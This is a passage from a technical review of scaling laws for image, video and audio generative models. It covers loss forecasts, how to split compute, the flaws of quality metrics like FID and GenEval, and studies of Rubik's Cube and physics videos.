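Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, did train larger models to check their forecasts. They fitted a curve to four models, from 17 million to 260 million parameters, trained on 2 to 12 billion tokens from 17-frame clips at 256 by 256 pixels. Their formula is the Chinchilla one written slightly differently, with T for training tokens:

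L(T, N) = (T_c/T)^0.2917 + (N_c/N)^0.3188 + 0.4856

The team found that video models are very sensitive to the learning rate and batch size, so it first fitted a formula for the best value of each. It then tested its loss forecasts on two models outside the range of the fit. The first had 1.07 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest model in the fit, and trained on 10 billion tokens. Its loss differed from the forecast by 0.03%. The second had 0.72 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens, about twelve times as many as any run in the fit. Its loss differed from the forecast by 0.15%. Training the second model used 5.85 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost 100 times the largest budget in the team's IsoFLOP analysis.

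These errors are small, but they were measured on small models. Yin and colleagues note that Movie Gen, Meta's video model from the same year, had 30 billion parameters, and warn that their constants may not apply to larger models at higher resolution.

Ge and colleagues fitted video separately, with 30 runs on five-second clips whose training curves cover 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP:

L(N, D) = 0.124 + 8.07·N^(−0.330) + 145.2·D^(−0.394)

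The typical error was 0.49%, more than twice the error for images. The fit used only the final loss of each run, and the amount of training data varied only fivefold, which makes the data term hard to estimate.

The largest test is the driving-video model with 9 billion parameters. Besnier and colleagues had fitted several curves to more than 200 smaller runs, and two of them gave a forecast for this model. One uses model size alone, at a fixed 10 million training clips, with N in millions of parameters:

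L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041·N^(−0.2125)

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Write 9 billion parameters as N = 9,000.
2. Raise it to the power: 9,000^(−0.2125) = 0.1445.
3. Multiply by 0.1041 to get the reducible loss, 0.0150.
4. Add the floor, 0.0595, to get 0.0745.

(The published figure is 0.0746, and the difference is rounding.) The other curve uses compute, with C in units of 10¹² FLOP:

L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.15443)

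For a model with 9 billion parameters trained on 10 million clips, C is 1.438 × 10⁹ and the published forecast of the loss is 0.0753. The model reached a loss of 0.0781. The reported error of 3.6% is relative to the forecast based on compute, and the error is 4.5% relative to the forecast based on model size.

The comparison also makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because the model trained on 12 million clips, not 10 million. Adding the extra compute to the formula lowers the forecast to about 0.0747 and raises the error to 4.4%.

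After training, Besnier and colleagues fitted a curve to the 9-billion-parameter model's loss during training. The curve levels off at 0.0748, and they treat this as independent confirmation of the forecast because it is close to 0.0753. But the forecast was for the loss after 10 million clips, while 0.0748 is the loss the model would approach with unlimited training. According to this curve, the model would never reach 0.0746, the loss that the size curve had predicted for it at 10 million clips.

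### What a small percentage error means

Yin and colleagues repeated their video exercise on single images, again with a test model of 1.07 billion parameters. They forecast a loss of 0.6414 and the actual loss was 0.6340, an error of 1.2%, which they describe as accurate. But their fitted floor was 0.6183, so the predicted reducible loss was 0.6414 − 0.6183 = 0.0231 and the actual reducible loss was 0.6340 − 0.6183 = 0.0157. The forecast overestimated the reducible loss by 47%.

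The same calculation for the driving model gives a different ranking of the forecasts. A plus sign means the forecast was too high, so the model did better than expected.

| Forecast | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Fitted floor | Error in total loss | Error in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, images | 0.6414 | 0.6340 | 0.6183 | +1.2% | +47% |
| Besnier and colleagues, compute curve | 0.0753 | 0.0781 | 0.0522 | −3.6% | −11% |
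| Besnier and colleagues, size curve | 0.0746 | 0.0781 | 0.0595 | −4.5% | −19% |

The image forecast has the smallest error in total loss but by far the largest in reducible loss. Only about 2.5% of the image model's loss was reducible, compared with about a third of the driving model's loss on the compute curve. The smaller the reducible share, the more easily a forecast can predict it poorly and still have a small error in total loss. If only 2.5% of the loss had been reducible in the two video tests by Yin and colleagues, their errors of 0.03% and 0.15% would have been about 1% and 6% of the reducible loss, so those forecasts do well even on this stricter measure.

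The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it relies on a floor that nobody observes. If the true floor for the image model were 0.600, only 3% lower than the fitted one, the overestimate would shrink from 47% to 22%. Comparing against the largest model in the fit avoids this problem because it requires no floor. By that comparison, the driving model achieved a little under two thirds of the predicted improvement, as noted earlier.

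The image forecast was too pessimistic and the driving forecast too optimistic, so a forecaster can't simply correct for a known bias.

### How to split compute between size and data

To forecast the lowest loss for a given compute budget, a developer also has to know how to divide that budget between model size and data. In all the studies, the best model size grows as a power of compute, but the exponent differs between them. Model size and data grow at the same rate if the exponent is 0.5, and model size grows faster if it is higher.

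| Study | Medium | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Images | 0.57 | 14× |
| Chickering and colleagues | Images | 0.50 | 10× |
| Ge and colleagues | Images | 0.48–0.52 | 9–11× |
| Ge and colleagues | Video | 0.53–0.56 | 11–13× |
| Yin and colleagues | Video | 0.41–0.43 | 7× |

Poor tuning could explain why Liang and colleagues' exponent for images is higher than the others. The best learning rate changes as a model grows, so a rate chosen for a small model can be wrong for a large one. Ge and colleagues developed rules for adjusting the settings of each part of the network with its size, then repeated their image study without those rules, using one learning rate throughout. The exponent rose from about 0.5 to 0.58–0.59, close to Liang and colleagues' value. A developer who used the higher exponent to plan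 for 1,000 times more compute would build a model about twice as large as it should be. Yin and colleagues had already criticised Liang and colleagues for small batches and impractical settings.

Yin and colleagues found the same bias in video. When the learning rate and batch size were fixed instead of tuned, the exponent from their IsoFLOP curves rose from 0.41 to 0.52, which implies putting slightly more of any extra compute into model size than into data. Fitting a loss formula to the same runs gave an exponent of 0.36, which instead implies putting most of the extra compute into data. With tuned settings, the loss formula gave 0.43, close to the 0.41 from the IsoFLOP curves.

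Both groups tuned carefully, so tuning does not explain their opposite conclusions about video. Ge and colleagues suggest that video needs more capacity because the model has to track moving objects and the camera as well as appearance. At their largest budgets, they find that model size should grow faster than data. Their IsoFLOP analysis extends to 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 50 times the limit of Yin and colleagues' analysis, so the two groups may have measured different parts of a trend that changes with compute. They also used different clips and network designs. The evidence that size should grow faster is fairly weak. When Ge and colleagues refitted their video formula to random subsets of the models, 80% of the resulting exponents fell between 0.47 and 0.80, a range that includes equal growth in model size and data.

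Two studies can also agree on the exponent and still recommend quite different models. Chickering and colleagues put the best ratio at about 200 image tokens per parameter, and nearly every variation of their method gave a figure between 183 and 202. Solving the image formula in *Chimera* for 10²¹ FLOP gives about 80 tokens per activated parameter. Both figures are well above the 20 tokens per parameter usual for text. They are hard to compare with each other, because *Chimera*'s counts only activated parameters and because the best ratio depends on resolution. Chickering and colleagues found that it rose from about 165 at 256 by 256 pixels, the size used in *Chimera*, to about 247 at 768 by 768. Larger images contain many more tokens, so the number of images per parameter fell from about 0.64 to 0.11.

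These disagreements matter more for the design of a model than for its loss. Under the image formula in *Chimera*, a model twice the best size for 10²¹ FLOP, trained on half the data, has a loss only about 0.25% higher than the best one, an increase equal to 2.6% of the reducible loss. Chickering and colleagues found that diffusion models have a similar tolerance for too much data. Doubling the best ratio of data to parameters at the same compute raised their loss by less than 0.5%, compared with about 4% for one family of language models. Training a diffusion model on far too little data raised the loss much more, so Chickering and colleagues advise developers who are unsure to choose a smaller model and more data.

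Developers who train a model on images and video together must make a third decision, which is how to mix the two. Ge and colleagues tried mixtures from one to five images per video clip. The mixture with the lowest loss on images went from about 4:1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 3:1 at 10¹⁹. The lowest loss on video came from a 1:1 mixture at every budget, but they didn't try mixtures with more video, which might do better. The best mixture therefore depends on how much the developer values each medium.

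### Speech and music

Speech models also follow scaling laws. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) found the best model size at seven compute budgets for autoregressive models that represent sound as a sequence of codes. The best amount of data grew faster than the best model size, so the ratio of tokens to parameters has to keep rising with compute, whereas it is fixed for text and Chickering and colleagues found it nearly fixed for images. The paper cites a possible reason from DeepSeek's work on language models, which is that data with less information per token calls for more tokens. The researchers describe their analysis as the first of its kind for such audio models, so nobody has yet shown how the result depends on the choice of codes.

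*Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) trained each configuration of its diffusion speech models at least three times with different random seeds, to separate real differences in loss from chance, and then fitted the loss to model size and data. Predicting task scores from size and data without going through the loss gave large errors. Fitting the loss curve and the link from loss to score together avoided these errors. For speech, the loss therefore seems to be a useful intermediate step even for someone who only cares about the score.

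The closest evidence for music comes from models that learn to match recordings with written descriptions. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) describes such models, trained on 365 million pairs, and measures their errors on a set of benchmarks. Errors on everyday sounds stopped falling at about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while errors on music and speech were still falling at 1.1 × 10²¹, the largest budget tested. Speech errors barely fell until training compute reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single curve fitted to all audio would miss these differences. Because these models do not generate anything, the results give no exponent for the loss of a music generator.

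### Scaling collapse

The forecasts so far concern the loss at the end of training. A related regularity, called scaling collapse, concerns the shape of the whole training curve. Researchers had already found it in language models, and Chickering and colleagues looked for it in diffusion models. They rescaled each model's loss curve as

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

where x is the fraction of the training compute spent so far and L₀ is the fitted floor. The result is the reducible loss as a multiple of its final value, so every curve ends at 1. If a small model's reducible loss is 1.2 times its final value halfway through training, collapse means that a large model's will be too.

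They trained the three smallest models, with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters, four times each to measure how much the curves vary by chance. After the first 15% of training, the differences between model sizes were no bigger than the differences between repeat runs of a single model. A developer could use this to detect problems, because a large run that leaves the common curve probably has something wrong with its settings. In principle, the developer could also estimate a run's final loss from its early part. However, the evidence only covers models up to 250 million parameters, and the raw curves are so noisy that the pattern is visible only after smoothing. The calculation also needs a value for the floor, which in this study fell from 0.387 to 0.005 when one model was left out.

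The driving study provides a partial check at larger scale. Besnier and colleagues fitted a separate training curve to each of their eleven smaller models, and the exponents averaged 0.74, with no trend as the models grew. The 9-billion-parameter model's exponent was 0.73, close to that average, even though its loss was higher than forecast. This suggests that the shape of a training curve may be easier to extrapolate than the level of the loss.

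### A law based on information

*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a different quantity, model information. It measures how much a generated image reveals about which network made it, and so how strongly the output depends on the particular training images. Suppose a researcher trains several identical networks, each on its own random sample of the same image collection. A generated image clearly shows which network made it if the networks have memorised their training images, but gives almost no clue if they have all learned the same general distribution.

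The team trained networks of four sizes, from 6.7 to 83 million parameters, on sets of 10 to 100,000 images, with four networks for each combination. In outline, the fitted law is

I(P, M) = F(P) + E(P, M)

where P is the number of parameters and M the number of training images. F is what remains even when all the networks train on the same images. E stays roughly constant while the networks memorise, drops around a critical number of images that grows with the network, and then falls in proportion to 1/M. The researchers derived this form from a simplified case that they could solve exactly, and fitted nine constants to the measurements. When they replaced the derived form with a generic S-shaped curve, the fit was noticeably worse.

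The law can also be used to forecast FID. Just after memorisation stops, the images are new but blurred, and FID gets worse for a while as the training set grows. After that, FID improves steadily as E falls, and Pai and colleagues fitted a line to this relation. To test the whole method, they fitted it to the three smaller sizes and predicted the result for the largest on 250,000 images. Model information came within 7% of the forecast and FID within 15%, and none of the generated images were copies, as predicted.

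This is a real extrapolation, and it doesn't use the training loss, so a wrong estimate of the loss floor can't affect it. It is still far from a forecast for a commercial generator. The test network had 83 million parameters and took no prompts, and the training set was only 2.5 times larger than any in the experiments. The law has no term for compute or length of training. It also requires training several networks on separate samples of the data, which would multiply the cost of a large model. Pai and colleagues leave a version for existing large models to future work.

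## Do automatic quality scores follow predictable curves?

Automatic quality scores mostly follow predictable curves within one family of models. Since 2021, researchers have fitted power laws in training compute to FID and several similar scores, and the curves describe the existing runs fairly well. Few have then tested a curve on a larger model, though Pai and colleagues did so on a small scale. A bigger problem for forecasters is that the best way to allocate compute depends on which score is used, and some scores can improve when the images do not.

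### What the scores compare

To compute FID, a researcher generates a large set of images, usually 50,000, and passes both these and a set of real images through Inception-V3. This is an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each image it produces 2,048 numbers, called features. The researcher then works out the average of the features in each set (μ) and their covariance (Σ), which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. In the notation of *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026), with r for real and g for generated:

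FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2))

Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image had only one feature, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose real images average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and generated ones average 9 with a standard deviation of 1. The FID is then 1 + 4 = 5, and 4 of those points come from the generated images being less varied than the real ones. FID is calculated for a whole set of images, so it can't be used to score a single picture.

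KID uses the same Inception features as FID but a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, which avoids some of FID's statistical flaws. CMMD also uses the maximum mean discrepancy, but with features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIPScore measures how closely CLIP's features for an image match those for the prompt, so it needs no real images.

A common choice for video is VBench, which splits quality into separate dimensions and measures each with its own tool. According to *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), VBench compares features between frames to check that a subject keeps its appearance, and tracks pixel movement to check whether motion is smooth.

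### The first curves

In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) trained diffusion models of four sizes on 64-by-64-pixel images. When they plotted FID against training compute on logarithmic axes, the points fell roughly on a straight line above an assumed floor, which suggests a power law. They called the result preliminary. FID fit a power law better than the statistical error on held-out images did, so a quality score can be at least as regular as the model's statistical error.

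The regularity held for only one training objective. Switching to an objective that directly targets the statistical error improved that error from 3.62 to 3.57 bits per dimension but worsened the FID from 28.0 to 56.7. Ho and colleagues had found the same trade-off a year earlier.

A year later, Peebles and Xie compared 12 diffusion transformers, combining four network sizes with three patch sizes. The models needed between 0.3 billion and 118.6 billion operations for one pass over an image. After 400,000 training steps, those that used more operations per image had clearly lower FIDs. Cutting the image into smaller patches adds operations but not parameters, and it also lowered FID, so parameter count alone would have predicted FID poorly.

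Extra computing at generation time did not make up for a smaller network. The second-largest network reached an FID of 25.9 with 1,000 steps and 80.7 trillion operations per image, while the largest reached a better FID of 23.7 with 128 steps and 15.2 trillion operations.

Adding guidance at a scale of 1.5 lowered the FID of Peebles and Xie's best model from 9.62 to 2.27.

### Curves for four scores at once

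A curve fitted to scores measured at one guidance setting may therefore reflect the setting as much as the model. In *Abra*, Chickering and colleagues tried a range of guidance scales for each model and each score, and kept the best result. The best scale fell as models grew and as they trained for longer, so a single fixed scale would have favoured some model sizes and ranked the models in the wrong order.

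With guidance tuned in this way, FID, KID, CLIPScore and CMMD all followed the same form in compute:

M(C) = A·C^(−α) + F

F is a floor, like the irreducible loss, and the power term changes sign for CLIPScore because a higher CLIPScore is better. When the researchers refitted the curves separately at each guidance scale, the exponents changed little. Guidance therefore affects the level of a score much more than the rate at which it improves, which helps extrapolation as long as the forecaster doesn't mix guidance scales.

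The fits are looser than those for loss. Chickering and colleagues could not estimate a floor for KID from their data, so they fitted a pure power law. Its exponent was about 0.11, and it explained 90% of the variation. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts KID by 22%, and halving KID takes about 500 times the compute. They left out the smallest model, so each curve is fitted to at most five model sizes, and they did not train a larger model to test the predictions.

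Compute is also a poor predictor of a score unless the forecaster knows how the developer divided it between model size and training length. When the researchers pooled checkpoints from models of every size, compute explained less than 10% of the variation in the scores that compare sets of images. A small model trained for a long time and a large one stopped early can use the same compute but score very differently.

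The best division also depends on the score. For each score, Chickering and colleagues estimated the best number of image tokens per parameter and how that ratio changes with compute. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents. KDD measures the same kind of distance as KID but uses features from DINOv2, a newer network trained on images without labels.

| Score | Source of features | Best tokens per parameter | Growth in model size for 100 times the compute | Growth in data |
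|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Inception | 182 | 7.6× | 13× |
| KID | Inception | 257 | 7.6× | 13× |
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 153 | 11× | 8.9× |
| CMMD | CLIP | 294 | 14× | 7.2× |
| KDD | DINOv2 | 121 | 11× | 8.7× |
| Training loss | none | about 200 | 10× | 10× |

FID and KID improve fastest when most of the extra compute goes into data, while CLIPScore and CMMD improve fastest when more of it goes into a larger model. CMMD has the highest best ratio of data to parameters at first, but that ratio falls as compute grows. The difference between metrics seems to come from the network that supplies the features. KID and KDD use the same kind of distance, but the best ratio rises with compute for KID and falls for KDD, so the distance can't explain the difference.

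The cause is unclear. Classifiers like Inception tend to rely on texture more than shape, whereas CLIP's features concentrate on the main objects. One guess is that matching the textures of a whole image collection takes more examples, while drawing the right objects takes a bigger network.

Anyone who forecasts a single score therefore also assumes a plan for spending the compute. A curve for the best FID at each budget applies only if the developer allocates compute to optimize FID. If the developer optimizes CMMD instead, the model will be larger, train on less data, and miss the FID forecast even if the FID curve is exactly right. The safest prediction from these fits is that more compute will improve the scores, since all of them improved with compute. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because the fits don't show how much better pictures look when KID falls by 22%.

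### How much of a score is chance

Training a network involves random choices, so two runs of the same recipe give models with different scores. For *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of one image model, changing only the random seed, and generated ten sets of images from each copy. The 250 resulting FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69.

Most of that spread came from training. The standard deviation was 0.44 between networks and 0.14 between sets of images from one network, a ratio of 3.2. Researchers who report an error bar usually generate several sets of images from one trained network, so the error bar leaves out the larger variation between networks.

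Dufour and colleagues then varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying the noise mixed into the images during training reproduced 77% of the full spread, varying the network's random starting values 67%, and varying the order of the data 51%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap and standard deviations don't add.) As a control, they repeated the training with every seed fixed, and the spread almost vanished because only tiny rounding differences between processors remained.

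The noise persisted across four model sizes and up to 2 million training steps, with the standard deviation between networks staying between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average FID (median 1.3%). Tuning guidance separately for each network and each set of images lowered the average FID from about 34.7 to 7.4 and roughly halved the relative spread, but it also moved eight of the 25 networks by at least five places in the ranking.

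The luckiest run of the largest model reached the same FID in 1 million steps as the unluckiest did in 2 million. A developer comparing two training methods with one run each could easily conclude that one method needs half as many steps when the difference is just luck.

Random error matters less in a forecast that spans a wide range of compute. Suppose FID falls 20% from one model to another with ten times the compute, and each score has a random error of 1.3%. If FID follows a pure power law, random error alone would put a forecast for a third model, with 100 times the compute of the second, off by about 5%. The same random error would obscure a 1% improvement between two models of the same size.

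The 1.3% figure is for one type of diffusion model, trained on labelled photographs and scored with FID. Dufour and colleagues did not test text-to-image models or any model near commercial scale, where the noise could be larger or smaller.

### How a score improves when images do not

Averaging over many runs would not correct a score that measures the wrong thing. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest check of FID against human judgment. Over 1,000 paid participants judged individual images as real or fake, and each of the 41 models, spread across four datasets, did well if its images often passed as real. None of the 17 automatic measures tested correlated strongly with the human results when computed in the usual way.

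The errors consistently disadvantaged diffusion models. These models produced the most convincing images on three of the four datasets, but FID often ranked them below GANs, an older type of generator trained to fool a second network. Stein and colleagues found that a lack of variety did not explain the diffusion models' worse scores. Much of the error came from Inception. On portraits, the regions that most affected FID were typically outside the person's face. Replacing Inception's features with DINOv2's brought the distance into line with the human judgements.

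FID also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Nichol and Dhariwal found that generating more images lowered their FIDs by roughly 2 points. Dufour and colleagues review work showing that resizing or compressing images differently can change FID by as much as the gains claimed for new records. They also review evidence that matching the mix of object classes in the reference set lowers FID without visibly improving the images.

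A method's ranking can depend heavily on the features used to compute the score. Of the methods *BRICS* (2023) compares, Projected GAN had the best FID but the worst score on a version of FID that uses CLIP. According to *M3-Score* (2026), the researchers who proposed CMMD showed that FID can miss gradual improvements and that distorting the images can even improve the score.

These flaws matter less within one family of models, where the same bias probably affects every size similarly. They matter more when forecasting the best public model, because the lead may pass from one kind of generator to another. FID could stay flat or get worse after such a switch, even if viewers would notice the improvement at once.

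Video scores have similar weaknesses. Inbasekar and colleagues, who built a competing benchmark, point out that VBench's tools shrink frames to 224 by 224 pixels, which hides small flaws in motion. Its successor, VBench 2.0, scores each clip using a vision-language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Such models tend to answer yes unless the failure is glaring, which pushes scores towards the top and makes good generators hard to tell apart. Fréchet Video Distance, the video version of FID, gives better scores for realistic texture even when the motion is physically implausible.

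### When a benchmark fills up

FID has no fixed best value that generators are about to reach. Benchmarks that count successes do have one, and the best image models are now close to it on *GenEval* (2023), the object-detector test of prompt-following. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, collects these scores:

| Model | Overall | One object | Counting | Position | Colours matched to objects |
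|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| FLUX.2 [Dev] | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| FLUX.1 [Dev] | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Thirteen of the 14 models in the full list score between 0.82 and 0.90. Drawing a single object is a solved task, so the models now differ only in the harder categories.

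When GenEval scores are high and close together, the weaker model can score higher. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that one configuration reached 0.92, while the released model, which it considers stronger, scored 0.85. The paper also argues that GenEval no longer tracks human preference, because GPT-Image-2, the favourite in blind votes, ranks only mid-table among six models. GPT-Image-2 ranks second in the longer list, however, which weakens that example. The mismatch is clearer on DPG-Bench, another prompt-following test, where GPT-Image-2 ranks 13th out of 17.

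Some of the remaining failures are detector errors. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit of 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong. GPT-5.5, a general AI model, classified 190 of them (84%) as matching the prompt. If the same share applied to HiDream-O1-Image's failures, its real success rate would be about 98%. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes and the audit did not check for images that GenEval had wrongly passed.

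A benchmark in this state is a poor basis for extrapolation. FLUX.1 scored 0.66 and FLUX.2 scored 0.87, so another gain of the same size would give 1.08, above the maximum score of 1. It is more sensible to extrapolate the failure rate, which fell from 34% to 13% and would reach 5% with the same proportional drop. But if the detector wrongly fails more than 5% of images, no generator can reach that rate by drawing better pictures. The detector's errors set a floor on the failure rate, much like an irreducible loss, except that this floor comes from the test and a generator could get below it by producing images that suit the detector.

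Researchers respond by building harder tests. *EPIC* relies mainly on GenEval 2, which was designed to correct the drift in the original GenEval. GPT-Image-2 leads on Qwen-Image-Bench, another recent test, with about 65 out of 100 for English prompts. Nano Banana 2 scores 5 points higher than GPT-Image-1 on that test but slightly lower on GenEval.

*GenOlympiad* (2026) reports that its automatic marking agreed with the majority of three human judges on 348 of 365 questions, and that its scores track ratings from human votes. A new test separates models that older tests no longer distinguish, but it has no past scores to extrapolate from. Forecasters can rescore older models that are still available. Otherwise, they must choose between a long series of scores that has stopped changing and a new series with only a few scores.

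## Which abilities fail to improve in step with the loss?

Abilities that depend on getting a few details exactly right can improve far more slowly than the loss. In video, these include keeping track of things that are out of view and making objects move according to physics. A simulator can provide the correct answer for both, so researchers can compare the loss with the share of correct outcomes. In one such study, a model had a lower loss than a smaller model but was right less than a tenth as often.

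### The Rubik's Cube study

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, trained models to generate videos of a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. Each 3.3-second clip starts from a solved cube and shows nine turns, which the prompt lists in order. A fixed camera shows three of the six faces, so 12 of the 24 stickers are visible. Turns move stickers out of sight and back, so a model has to account for the hidden stickers to draw the right colours. The starting position and the list of turns determine every later position, so each clip has only one correct answer.

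The models had about 20, 30, 70, 120, 270, 550 and 1,000 million parameters. Each trained on up to 8 million clips, in the same order and without repeats. The researchers tried two designs at every size. One generates the whole clip at once and never got a full clip right. The other generates the clip in short pieces, each conditioned on the ones before, and the results below are for this design.

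To score a clip, a program looks at the first still frame after each turn. It takes the median colour at each visible sticker's position and matches it to the nearest of the cube's six colours, counting unreadable stickers as wrong. This gives three scores over 100 clips held back from training:

- Sticker accuracy is the share of visible stickers with the right colour.
- Frame accuracy is the share of still frames in which all 12 visible stickers are right.
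- Full-trajectory accuracy is the share of clips in which all nine still frames are right.

The validation loss roughly followed a power law as models and training sets grew. After 1.5 million clips, the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter one, but its frame accuracy was 3.67% against 41.00%. The gap was wider at equal compute. At about 0.1 petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), the large model scored 0.3% and the small one 44.6%. With more training the large model overtook the small one, reaching 83.7% at 3.14 petaflop-days. The model with the lower loss was eventually more accurate, but its loss was a very poor guide to its accuracy earlier in training.

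Within a single model, a lower loss generally came with higher accuracy, but loss was a less reliable guide to accuracy across different models, even ones of the same size. Guo and colleagues trained two models of about 95 million parameters, one with more layers and the other with wider layers. After 1 million clips, their losses differed by 1%, but their frame accuracies were 24% and 37%.

The researchers chose the learning rate on a 35-million-parameter model and used it for every size, so poor tuning may have held the largest model back. Poor tuning could explain a slow start, but not why the largest model's accuracy was so low when its loss was already better than the smaller model's.

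### Two forecasts from one curve

Guo and colleagues also estimated how much compute a model would need to reach 98% frame accuracy. They sorted the saved models by training compute, kept each one that set a new record, and fitted a power law to the error:

1 − a = A·C^(−α)

Here a is accuracy and C is compute in petaflop-days. They fitted the middle and final thirds of the records separately, with 16 points in each. The two columns of predicted accuracy below are calculated from their constants.

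| Points in the fit | A | α | Accuracy at 3.14 petaflop-days | Accuracy at 31.4 | Petaflop-days for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle third | 0.336 | 0.218 | 74% | 84% | 422,700 |
| Final third | 0.561 | 1.055 | 83% | 98.5% | 23.55 |

The two estimates of the compute needed to reach 98% differ by a factor of about 18,000. The largest model reached 83.7%, and the estimates are 7.5 times and about 135,000 times the compute it used to get there. The lower amount is well within reach of a company. For full-trajectory accuracy, the estimates are 249 petaflop-days and 1.4 × 10¹⁴ petaflop-days.

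A forecaster with only the middle third would have been too pessimistic, predicting 74% at the point where the model scored 83.7%. The steeper curve may be wrong too, because accuracy often rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a fit to the quick part will underestimate the training needed for the last few percent. Guo and colleagues present the figures as illustrations and warn against using them as training budgets. Forecasts of loss depend far less on which points go into the fit, as with Chickering and colleagues' curves for image models.

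### What makes the cube hard

The puzzle is easy for a neural network. Guo and colleagues gave the same task to a network of 2.8 million parameters that predicts sticker colours as symbols instead of drawing them. After 20 turns, it predicted every visible sticker correctly in 99.86% of cases. The autoencoder preserved every sticker in the test clips, so it doesn't explain the errors either.

Most of the difficulty comes from the hidden faces. Adding a second view, so that all six faces were visible, raised the frame accuracy of a 270-million-parameter model from 35% to 93%. With three faces visible, a similar model performed the requested ninth turn correctly in 80.6% of clips but had all the colours right in only 0.3%. A viewer would see a normal-looking cube turning as requested, and would have to work through the moves to find the mistake.

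Training on more clips helped little at a fixed model size. The 120-million-parameter model went from 48.11% to 49.33% when its training grew from 5 to 8 million clips. Extra supervision helped much more. The team had a 20-million-parameter model predict the colours of all 24 stickers as well as the video, and fed its predictions for the visible stickers back into the video generator. The simulator supplied the correct colours during training but not during generation. After 3 million clips, frame accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 31.1% for the same model without the extra task. A video-only model with 550 million parameters needed 30 times the compute to reach 67.1%.

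No curve fitted to the video-only models would have predicted that jump. But the method relies on labels designed by hand for one toy, and Guo and colleagues say it may not work for other scenes.

### Simulated collisions

The cube study tests models on the kind of clip they trained on. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests models on other kinds. A model that has learned a physical law should make accurate predictions for speeds and sizes that were not in its training clips.

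The researchers simulated simple scenes in two dimensions. In the collision scene, two balls of different sizes move towards each other and bounce apart without losing energy. Both have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. The model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generates the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program measures each ball's speed after the collision in the generated clip and compares it with the speed in the simulation. Two other scenes show a ball rolling at constant speed and a ball thrown sideways that falls under gravity. For each scene, the researchers trained models of 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million clips.

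Training covered speeds from 1 to 4 units and radii from 0.7 to 1.5. Within those ranges, bigger models and more data steadily reduced the error. For the ball at constant speed, the 310-million-parameter model's average speed error was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 that comes from measurement. Outside the ranges, the same model's error was 0.427. Scaling up did not reliably reduce the error there. As the training set grew tenfold at each step, the 90-million-parameter model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 and then to 0.358. Errors in collisions were also about ten times larger outside the training range than inside it.

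Kang and colleagues then tested new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and balls. They reserved ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Ten people judged whether the generated clips obeyed physics. SSIM, in the last column, measures how closely the generated frames resemble the true ones, with 1 meaning identical.

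| Parameters | Combinations in training | Judged wrong, familiar combinations | Judged wrong, new combinations | SSIM, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% | 0.943 |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% | 0.950 |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% | 0.951 |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% | 0.949 |

Scaling worked well here, as training on more combinations cut the failures from 67% to 10%, and the larger model failed less than half as often as the smaller one. The similarity score (SSIM) barely reflected the improvement, rising by 0.001 between 30 and 60 combinations while the share of wrong clips nearly halved. Each combination had 100,000 clips, so the training set grew along with the variety, but all the models trained for the same number of steps. The team concludes that developers should add variety rather than just more clips.

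### Copying the nearest example

Kang and colleagues argue that the models fail outside their training range because they imitate the closest training example instead of applying a rule. The researchers designed several experiments to show this.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on clips of fast balls moving from left to right, then gave it the opening frames of a clip of a slow ball. In the video it generated, the ball sped up. They trained a second model on the same clips plus mirror images, in which fast balls move from right to left. Given a slow ball moving right, this model sometimes made it turn round and go left, which violates the laws of motion. It may have done so because a mirrored clip was the closest match in its training data.

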